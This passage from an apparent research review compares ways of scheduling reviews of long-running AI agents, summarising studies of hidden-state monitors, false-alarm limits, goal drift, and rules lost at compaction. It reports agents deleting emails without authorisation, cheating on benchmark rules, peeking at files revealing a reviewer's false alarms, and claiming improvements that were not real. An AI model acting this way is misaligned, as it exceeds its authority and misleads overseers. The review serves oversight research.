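| Agent requests and fixed interval | 69.00% | 7.79 | 1.17 |

An agent with no recovery system solved 67.89% of tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that adapting the interval improves the timing of reviews, but the results in the table only partly support this. The adaptive interval did nearly eight points better than the fixed one when the agent could also request reviews, but two points worse when it couldn't. The two-point difference is six tasks and could easily be chance. It is also unclear why letting the agent request reviews lowered the success rate by more than five points when the interval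 was fixed.

When reviews happened only at the agent's request, about 23% led to a rollback, compared with about 8% when they happened only at a fixed interval. This suggests that the agent could tell to some extent when it was in trouble, although the reviewer may also have been more willing to approve a rollback because the agent had asked for one.

DeepSeek-V3 asked for a review more than three times per task when its own requests were the only trigger, but the frontier models that Asawa and colleagues tested rarely used their advice tool. A request can show that an agent has run out of ideas but not that it is confidently wrong, so Yu and colleagues kept the scheduled reviews as a safeguard.

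### Signals from inside the model

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, may hold information about trouble that its text doesn't show. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, used them to decide when a cheap agent should hand a task to an expensive one. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. The researchers first recorded the cheap agent's hidden states in past successes and failures. During a new run, LEASH compares the current state *h* with both groups after every action:

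*u*(*h*) = *d*<sup>2</sup><sub>success</sub>(*h*) − *d*<sup>2</sup><sub>failure</sub>(*h*).

Here *d* is the distance from the centre of each group, adjusted for how the measurements normally vary together. A high score means the state is closer to past failures. The task moves to the stronger agent, Claude Opus 5, the first time the score exceeds a threshold. The check adds almost no computation because the cheap agent has already computed its hidden states.

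The signal is weak at any single turn. For the two models the researchers tested this way, a randomly chosen turn from failing work scored higher than one from successful work only 57.5% and 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal still contained some information about timing. On the tasks that LEASH transferred most often, transferring at the moment it chose led to 64.6% success, compared with 60.4% when the researchers shuffled the timing.

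Users can't access Opus 5's hidden states, so LEASH monitors it indirectly after the transfer. Every third step, the cheap model reads the stronger agent's history and proposes an action, and LEASH scores the cheap model's hidden state. If the score is high, LEASH discards the stronger agent's pending action and prompts that agent to reconsider with more reasoning effort. The method assumes that situations that are difficult for the cheap model also tend to be difficult for the stronger one. It could therefore miss mistakes that only the stronger model makes, and it could also miss any mistake made between checks.

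With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the cheap model, adding this monitoring raised overall success from 67.94% to 73.66%, for less than one cent more per task. On the 31 tasks where a probe triggered an intervention, success was 64.5% with monitoring and 48.4% without it, a difference of five tasks. But the monitored version also solved about seven more of the 137 transferred tasks where no probe triggered an intervention. So only about a third of the total gain of 15 tasks came from runs in which the monitor intervened. The rest may be ordinary variation between runs, and Wang, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the interventions.

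### Limiting false alarms

A false alarm matters more when the monitor ends the run than when it gives advice, because an agent can still succeed after bad advice. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeBet, a monitor that limits how often it stops runs that would have succeeded.

LeBet learns its rules from completed runs rather than from a designer's judgement. The researchers started with 5,356 simple conditions, such as a certain number of tool errors or repeated actions within a given stretch of the run. They then searched for combinations that were true on most turns of failed runs but less often in successful ones. The chosen monitor has seven rules and fires on any turn where at least one of them applies.

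One firing doesn't stop the run. LeBet keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and changes at every turn. If the monitor fires, LeBet multiplies the evidence by

*e*<sup>*λ*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *pe*<sup>*λ*</sup>),

and if it stays silent, by

1 / (1 − *p* + *pe*<sup>*λ*</sup>).

The reference level *p* is a firing rate that separates most successful runs from the failing runs that the monitor should catch, and *λ* sets how much each turn changes the evidence. With the learned values, *p* = 0.78 and *λ* ≈ 0.328, a firing multiplies the evidence by 1.066 and a silent turn multiplies it by 0.768. One silent turn therefore cancels about four firings. LeBet stops the run when the evidence reaches 100.

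In a test with a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B, LeBet stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, saving 34.46% of the tokens. The other 69 failing runs continued to the end, so LeBet is better at saving money on some hopeless runs than at finding every failure.

Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of stopping a successful run. In the simplest case, with their settings and a reference level that is right for 90% of successful runs, the limit is 11%. The limit is higher when the level has to be learned from a limited sample. The observed rate was 13.64%, but 22 successful runs are too few to test the limit, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the training runs and that the learned monitor would behave similarly if its training data changed slightly. A developer who switched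 to a different agent could no longer rely on the guarantee.

The protection against false alarms causes a long delay. The researchers allowed no intervention before turn 50, but the formula rules it out until turn 73. That is when the evidence would first reach 100 if the monitor fired at every turn from the start. The date-fixing run would have ended 13 turns earlier.

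## Experiments in which the review waits until the agent stops

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of limit-triggered and fixed-interval review using the same agent, tasks and reviewer. The nearest experiments compare a review at the end of a task with reviews during it, or with no review, and most change more than the timing. None uses a token limit as the trigger, so the effect of reviewing every million tokens, for example, remains untested.

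### Checking at the end or along the way

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of review timing uses human overseers. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants checked every step of one task and only the final result of the other four. When a result was wrong, they typically confirmed the error, read the history from the beginning to find its source, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Although they could take over from the agent at any moment, six were still unsure when to look.

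The researchers built this pattern into a model that spaces confirmations to minimise the expected time for the whole task. As an invented example, suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes one mistake at a random step in 70% of runs. If the user checks only at the end, a mistake means redoing 15.5 steps on average, which takes 310 seconds. If the user also checks after steps 10 and 20, it means redoing 5.5 steps on average, which takes 110 seconds. The two earlier checks save an average of 0.7 × 200 = 140 seconds per run, so they are worthwhile if they take less than 70 seconds each. The user also has a shorter history to search at each check.

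In the main study, 48 people supervised agents in three kinds of task, and each person tried both schedules. Confirming at the points the model chose cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred this schedule. This is good evidence for checking during a task when the user is present and ready to answer. On a run lasting hours, if the overseer has left the desk, the agent could wait longer for an answer than the check would save.

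The closest comparison with a language model as the reviewer comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested an earlier method called SAGE alongside LivePlan. In SAGE, an adviser model reads the whole record after the run has ended, without knowing whether the agent solved the task, and writes a new plan. The agent then starts the task again with that plan. The agents, advisers and tasks were the same as in the test of a review every five turns.

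| Agent | No review | Review at the end, then restart (SAGE) | Review every 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.76% | 18.79% | 28.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.17% | 18.18% | 26.14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.38% | 54.54% |

SAGE lowered the success rate of two of the three agents, but only by about eight and six tasks out of 264. Two runs without a reviewer had different outcomes on 42 and 30 tasks for these agents, so losses this small could easily be due to chance. The gap between SAGE and the five-turn reviewer, about 26, 21 and 11 tasks for the three agents, is harder to explain by chance. SAGE also cost more per task with every agent.

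Even so, the comparison doesn't show that reviewing at the end was the problem, because the five-turn reviewer advised an agent that was still working, while SAGE discarded the agent's work and replaced its plan. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved a task in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, on its original run. SAGE's adviser then wrote a new plan that put the change in a nonexistent file. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without changing any code. The adviser didn't know which runs had succeeded, so SAGE redid solved tasks as well as failed ones and risked losing the working solutions.

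### When the reviewer knows that the work has failed

A final review is much safer if it intervenes only in failed runs. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for supervising long-running agents, with an automatic manager that can audit a run when the agent is idle and its task isn't yet marked as solved. The manager splits the task into verifiable criteria, looks for evidence in the record and the agent's files, and sends the agent back to work with a report if something is missing.

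In the test, small models from the Qwen3.5 family had to produce 15 deliverables from a synthetic patient chart of 98 files. A program checked whether all 15 were present. If any were missing, a larger Qwen3.5 model audited the run once, and the agent could respond.

| Size of the agent model | Complete before the audit | Complete after the audit | Unfinished runs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 5 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 8 of 45 |
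| 2 billion | 27 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 8 of 23 |
| 4 billion | 22 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 17 of 28 |
| 9 billion | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 4 |

The four-billion-parameter model gained the most. It tended to save files to locations the sandbox blocked, so some of its deliverables never appeared. An audit works well for this mistake because a missing file is easy to notice and the agent can write it again. The audits used no more than 1% of the tokens.

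The completion rate could hardly have fallen, since the manager left finished runs alone. Some agents might also have found the missing files on a second attempt without an audit, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the manager's report. The program checked only whether the deliverables were present, so a file full of wrong figures counted as complete.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether agents' finished work was correct. They used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 software requests each. The agent works on one request, declares it done and then receives the next, which builds on the code it left. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests when given each one separately, but only 51% of the chains.

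The supervisor in these experiments is a set of hidden tests that runs each time the agent submits a request. If the submission fails, the agent receives a fixed message that reports that verification failed and asks for a repair but doesn't identify the fault. The agent gets one repair attempt before the next request. A perfect supervisor sends the message after every failure and never after correct work.

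In the main test of this supervisor, the agent kept one continuous conversation throughout the chain, and a chain counted as complete only if every request passed, either at first or after its repair. Cuadron and Gupta also tested imperfect supervisors, which rejected a share of correct submissions at random. The table gives the percentage of chains completed in a subset of 100.

| Supervisor | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
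|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Perfect | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 10% of correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 20% | 54% | 58% |
| Rejects 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Rejects 40% | 49% | 53% |
| Rejects 50% | 47% | 53% |

On all 280 chains, the perfect supervisor gave similar gains, from 43.9% to 59.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 52.1% to 68.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because an unsupervised chain failed at its first mistake, while a supervisor gave the agent a second chance. After the supervisor's message, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired only 30.0% of its mistakes and GPT-6 Astra only 45.4%.

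Making the feedback more specific helped more than repeating it. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46.4% of its mistakes in one round. With the bare message, it needed about three rounds to repair as many.

After a false alarm, the agents almost always changed their correct work, but they broke it less than 2% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, however, the agents received seven or eight false alarms per chain. These took up about a third of all model calls, and a broken repair ended 10 to 12 of the 100 chains. This accounts for most of the difference from the perfect supervisor.

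In an early version of this test, the agents could read files showing which alarms would be false. GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of runs. It left its correct work unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms in that version, and after 1.4% once the researchers hid the files. An agent that learns about its reviewer may therefore respond differently to a review, which could make a known schedule less effective.

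The same supervisor helped these two agents much less when each request and each repair started a new conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1.1 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra 2.9, and both gains could be due to chance. An agent in a new conversation has to work out what the code is for before it can repair it, and repairs more often broke something else. The results of the two versions are not directly comparable because the scoring also differed. In this version, a chain counted as complete if the final code passed every test, even if an earlier request had failed for a while. Other agents gained more from the supervisor in new conversations, with GLM-5.3 rising by 22.1 points.

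Few overseers have hidden tests, and a second model was a poor substitute for them. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of the ten models to judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time on average. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, so they would have stayed silent after most mistakes. The three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct implementations. False alarms at that rate would put the supervisor near the bottom of the table, and these models would also miss some real failures.

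### The agent's own claim to be finished

In most of these experiments, the review begins when the agent reports that its work is done. An overseer could save effort by reviewing only the runs in which the agent reports a problem, but this works only if the overseer can tell good work from bad by the agent's reports.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested a closely related claim, the agent's claim that a change was an improvement. In each run, their agent edited a website over six cycles to increase sign-ups, and a simulation hidden from the agent calculated how many users would sign up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles across nine runs, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of those cycles.

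If an agent claims an improvement after every change, good or bad, its claims give the overseer no information about which changes were good. When 44% of changes are improvements, a change that the agent calls an improvement still has a 44% chance of being one.

In three of the runs, the system accepted every change that the agent called an improvement. In one of them, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 after the first three changes. They then fell to 91 after the agent added a line about other customers, an email field and a testimonial, each of which it claimed would help. A reviewer checking the site after the sixth cycle would have seen that it was doing far better than the original, with no obvious sign that it had done better still three cycles earlier.

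A stronger model that read the files and changes, but not the sign-up figures, did only somewhat better. It rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted made the site worse. When the task was instead to meet five visible requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps, the same model made no mistakes. The agent's own claims were still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted because of them achieved nothing.

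This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs for each arrangement, so the percentages are rough. Park and Choi conclude that a reviewer fails when the evidence of success lies outside what it can read. The BOBA results suggest that having the requirements isn't always enough either, because Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers judged code against a written request and still did little better than chance. Five simple requirements are much easier to verify than the behaviour of a software project.

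BOBA also provides evidence about claims of completion, whereas the claims in Park and Choi's experiment were about improvement. In the first attempt at each chain, the agents' submissions passed the current request's tests 66% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake. An agent's claim that it has finished is therefore a reasonable signal to start a review, provided the review happens every time and uses evidence that the agent didn't write.

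*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes a system that makes the agent look at such evidence before it reports. The system adds two triggers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first prompts a review after the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out. The second fires when the agent is about to end its response, and determines whether a review is due. A review of the changes is due if a tool has failed or the plan has changed. A review of the results is due if the agent has carried out a plan, made 10 tool calls or worked for five minutes.

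The threshold of 10 tool calls only determines whether the agent has to review its work before it ends the response. Unlike a fixed interval, it doesn't interrupt the agent at the tenth call. In the date-fixing run, the tenth call would come around turn 10 and the review at turn 60. If the agent made only three calls in a minute and met none of the other conditions, it could finish without a review.

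For each review, the agent receives a checklist and must inspect the relevant code, data sources and execution records before recording a finding. Software organises this material into a graph that links each action to its evidence. The researchers ran Codex on five tasks based on known problems, once with the system and once without it.

The reviews of results found problems that a good score had hidden. In one task, the agent was about to choose a new classifier that scored 90 out of 120, compared with 86 for the existing one. The review found that eight of the new classifier's 80 extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, and the agent kept the existing classifier. In another task, four checks of an online service had all passed by reusing a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed these problems only when the review system was on.

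Five pairs of runs can show that the method can work but are too few to show how often it does, particularly since the tasks contained known problems of the kinds the checklists cover. A separate test used 50 software sessions containing a decision the user should have known about and 50 without one. With the evidence graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed attention but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the sessions that didn't need attention, but it also found only 54% of those that did.

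Evidence was harder to find in longer records. Without the graph, three reviewing models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the graph, they did so in 53% of the longest third. The longest sessions may have been harder for reasons other than length, but the result is a concern for any schedule in which the reviewer does all the reading at the end.

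### What a final review finds in time

A review at the end works best when the fault is still visible in the finished work and the agent can repair it without undoing much else. AgentGUI's missing deliverables meet both conditions, as do BOBA's failing tests when the supervisor reports them immediately. In the date-fixing run, a test comparing the printed dates with the correct ones would expose the failure at turn 60 even if the reviewer had read none of the record.

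Mistakes that later work builds on are harder to repair at the end. At request 8 of one BOBA chain, GPT-5.6 Sol added a way to declare command-line options. At request 9, in a new conversation, it rewrote the feature so that the earlier usage stopped working. It decided that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, ran the visible tests and reported that the work was complete. Two hidden tests failed, and they kept failing for the remaining 11 requests in the chain.

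Left alone, agents seldom recovered from such mistakes, and only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again. A request that followed an unnoticed mistake failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did when the agent started from the developers' code. In the continuous conversations, GPT-6 Astra failed 5.1% of requests that followed a repaired mistake and 28.2% of those that followed an unrepaired one. The repaired mistakes may have been less serious, so this difference probably overstates the benefit of a repair.

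When a review finds a problem late, the agent may also have to repeat work that was otherwise sound. In one of the Codex tasks, the agent compared two search methods on 24 problems. A tool failed partway through, and the agent's workaround changed how it generated random numbers, which made the comparison unfair. The review found this before the agent reported, but the agent still had to repeat all 1,920 evaluations. In another task, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) was more important. The review came before the agent had chosen a configuration, so a question to the user settled this and nothing had to be redone.

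Like the experiments on fixed intervals, these provide little evidence about irreversible actions, because they measured completed work, time and quality.

The timing of a final review depends largely on how much work the user hands over at once. A typical BOBA chain of 20 requests took between 182 and 739 model calls, depending on the agent, so the agent stopped after every 9 to 37 calls on average. For the agents that used the fewest calls, checking at each stop was about as frequent as reviewing every nine or ten turns. Cuadron and Gupta's results are therefore evidence for reviewing small pieces of finished work before the next piece begins. They don't show how much a single review after all 20 requests would have recovered.

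## Experiments on how drift grows and whether a later reader can find it

How short a review interval needs to be depends on how soon the agent goes wrong, which the experiments on schedules mostly don't record. Other researchers have studied how agents go wrong by pressing them to abandon a goal, labelling long runs step by step, or checking which instructions survive compaction. Several also tested reading the whole record afterwards, an alternative that takes less work than frequent checks.

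### Two goals in a trading simulation

For their *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The competing goal was to maximise profit. An agent couldn't do both, because the fast-growing stocks were the polluting ones. Each step was a trading quarter, in which the agent read the news and then bought or sold stocks. In the published example, the agent took about five turns to finish a quarter.

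The pressure came from emails from unhappy investors and articles about more successful rivals. None of these contained an instruction to change the agent's goal. In a second version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund held $5 billion, then notice that it had reached this amount and return to cutting emissions. The researchers set the profit phase in advance to last between 2 and 64 quarters, and measured drift over the ten quarters that followed.

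The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those in a run without pressure:

drift = *φ*<sub>baseline</sub> − *φ*<sub>test</sub>.

Here *φ* is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its assigned goal. Negative results count as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its money in low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure scores 0.2. A second score, for inaction, measures how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks the agent should have sold.

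The four models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt only stated the goal, pressure alone produced drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 for agents that had to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for agents that had to make a profit. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal removed nearly all of this drift, but wasn't enough when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters, or 14,785 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old stocks. Its conversation was more than 100,000 tokens long by the end of those runs.

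The agents drifted at the switch because the researchers had placed the change of goal there, so these token counts are not natural breaking points. GPT-4o mini showed some drift at every length tested, even after a profit phase of only two quarters. A longer phase made the drift worse, but apparently not because it contained more tokens. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, the agents drifted much less. When they filled the history with meaningless replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. Arike and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that agents continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. If so, a change in the task is a better reason for a review than any particular token count.

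The scores measure how far agents give in to constant pressure that researchers designed, so an overseer can't use them as the natural drift rate in the formula for the best review interval.

### Which intervals would have been soon enough

GPT-4o mini's 16-quarter case can still illustrate how the review interval relates to when drift begins. At five turns per quarter, the profit phase ends at turn 80, drift begins at turn 81 and the run ends at turn 130. The table assumes that the overseer recognises the drift at the first review after it begins.

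| Review schedule | First review after the switch | Quarters of drift by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 turns | Turn 85 | 1 |
| Every 20 turns | Turn 100 | 4 |
| Every 40 turns | Turn 120 | 8 |
| Every 75 turns | Turn 150 | Too late |
| Every 100 turns | Turn 100 | 4 |
| Every million total tokens, including re-read text | About turn 104 | About 5 |
| When the 128,000-token context window fills | After the run has ended | Too late |

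An interval of 100 turns does as well as one of 20 only because of when the switch happened. Any interval of up to 50 turns would put a review in the last ten quarters, whenever the switch came. To be sure of catching the drift within one quarter, the overseer would have to review every five turns. The conversation reaches only about 25,000 tokens by turn 130, so a review triggered by a full context window would never happen.

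The overseer also has to check what the agent failed to do, because the agents drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones as the profit phase grew longer. An overseer who read only its latest purchases would have missed the problem, which was visible in the portfolio.

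### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the trading simulation with models from 2025. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. A review interval chosen for GPT-4o mini would therefore be needlessly short for the newer models, at least for this kind of drift.

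The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them trade for ten more quarters. The system prompt still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. After a harder history, with a 32-quarter first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

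This is a problem for an overseer who reviews late, sends a correction and lets the agent carry on in the same conversation. After 30 quarters of drift, the agent's context would contain 30 examples of the wrong behaviour and one message against it. An earlier review would leave fewer examples. The overseer could instead restore a saved state from before the drift or start a new conversation, but a new conversation also loses useful knowledge, as in Cuadron and Gupta's tests. Neither method undoes the stock purchases the agent has already made.

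However, nobody sent the agents a correction in these experiments. In the closest test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude with reasoning switched. An explicit correction would be harder to overlook, and its wording may matter. In the test with GPT-4o mini's drifted history, GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt specified that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve that goal.

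Inherited drift also depends on the task. When the agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered from a drifted history. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices there made recovery easier.

Asking an agent what its goal is might save an overseer reading time, but a correct answer from several newer models would be weak evidence that the work was on track. Those models could state the right goal and still failed to pursue it. In the older experiments, agents' answers matched their behaviour well, and GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs that combined a switch with pressure.

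### Errors that lead to more errors

Agents also go wrong without anyone pressuring them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on benchmark tasks. The software engineering and computer use runs had a label for every step. A step counted as wrong if it committed the agent to something, was mistaken given the evidence available at the time, and led away from any solution.

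After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. The researchers conclude that one error makes another much more likely. Part of the increase may come from difficult tasks, where errors would cluster even if none caused the next. But when a language model classified the mistakes as either new or consequences of earlier ones, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

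At these rates, a first mistake would come after about 33 steps on average in software engineering and 19 in computer use. Software agents still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, largely because failing tests exposed it. Computer-use agents had less helpful feedback and solved only 19%. Multiplying each mistake rate by the share of these tasks left unsolved suggests that a mistake the agent won't recover from begins on about 0.8% of steps in software engineering and 4.3% in computer use. With the costs from the earlier example, the cost formula then gives a review about every 11 turns in software engineering and every five in computer use. This is a rough illustration, since the rates come from benchmarks and mix first mistakes with later ones, but it shows how much the best interval can depend on the feedback an agent gets from its work.

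In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually and no single mistake decided the outcome, so there is no clear point from which to measure detection delay.

Runs with a decisive mistake usually contain other errors too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs, in which annotators found 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per run. Only one error per run was critical. The agents later repaired 205 of the errors, while 104 lasted until the end. A reviewer who stepped in at every error would often interrupt an agent that would have fixed the problem itself.

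Much longer runs can collapse suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop, from which it rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so a review timed to that event would be no more likely to catch them than a review at another time.

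### Rules lost at compaction

Compaction can remove a rule at an identifiable turn, which makes the onset of drift easier to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. The software compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

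The summary kept the rule in only 25 of 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, agents deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30.

In the collections that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, reaching 100,000 tokens took about 120 turns for general tool-using agents, 230 for coding agents, 310 for research agents and 520 for ordinary chat. Whatever the number of turns, an agent that has lost the rule could delete an email in its first turn after compaction, so even a review every five turns could come too late. The summary would therefore have to be compared with the instructions, as suggested earlier, before the agent resumes.

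Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models broke rules because the rule was missing from their context or because the conversation was long. Seven models worked under rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break the rule. When the models could see the full history, none broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long conversation without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, and stopped when Chen restored the rule to the same summary.

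In a test on three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction from the user. Chen used very short summaries and followed them with a request that invited a violation, so the 30% rate does not represent everyday use either.

Repeated compaction causes further losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Omissions depended heavily on the model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Raising the token limit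 before compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 reduced the GPT models' averages from between 15 and 28 compactions per run to no more than two.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In the date-fixing run, the request to correct the dates would therefore be more likely to remain in the summary than the warning about the shared database. A test of the finished program might not reveal the loss, since compacting more often barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

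Agents also broke rules that were still in their context. In the program-rebuilding runs, they began cheating before the first compaction, so an overseer who waited until then to review them would have been too late to prevent it.

### Finding the mistake afterwards

An overseer who checks rarely might plan to make up for it by reading the complete record later. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models find errors in such records. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 records of agents at work, and the models had to identify each error's type and location. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

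Newer models still do poorly at this task. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs grew longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but each either raised too many false alarms or missed too many failures.

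Other studies also mostly found that errors are harder to locate in longer runs. *DeFA* (2026) compared several methods of finding the step that caused a failure. The best one was right 45.8% of the time on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs, although one Gemini model stayed fairly stable when it could reason first. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports no clear effect of length in one set of runs, but that test used a small model, and very long runs in another set were difficult.

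Some of this decline is arithmetic, because a random guess is right one time in 20 on a 20-step run and one time in 80 on an 80-step run. The comparisons are also between different runs, so they don't show whether a reviewer would do better by reading one long run in sections, where each section is shorter but later evidence is missing.

An overseer needs to know the exact step of the first mistake to roll a failing run back, but not to simply stop it. If the overseer restores a saved state from a few turns after the mistake, part of the drifted history remains and may lead the agent to drift again. Restoring a state from long before the mistake discards good work.

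Reading only the end of the record can miss a failure, because the final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and a keyword scan missed 77% of the 65. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A careful reader could discover the deletion afterwards but couldn't recover the data.

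There is less evidence about human readers. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two annotators independently marked first mistakes and agreed well on their location, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they used a purpose-built interface and were looking specifically for mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show how accurate a busy overseer would be at the end of a run of several hundred turns.

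Training helps model reviewers. Scout, a four-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs, located first mistakes better than the much larger general models. They also used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task, which raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method requires several attempts and an overseer who can safely discard the rest, so it suits isolated test environments better than an agent working on a live database.

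## Records of how deployed agents are supervised

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the review schedule. In everyday use, it depends mostly on the person who gave the agent its task, who may approve each command, watch and interrupt, or leave and come back later. Several developers have published records of this use, covering many more runs than the experiments. These records rarely compare schedules, and most count how often somebody stepped in rather than how much anybody read.

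### How long Claude Code works without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions in Claude Code and on nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API. In Claude Code, the researchers timed how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this period a "turn", but it can contain many cycles of reasoning and tool use, so "stretch" is a clearer name here.

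The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests the fall came from a rapidly growing user base and from people returning to more limited work tasks after the holidays.

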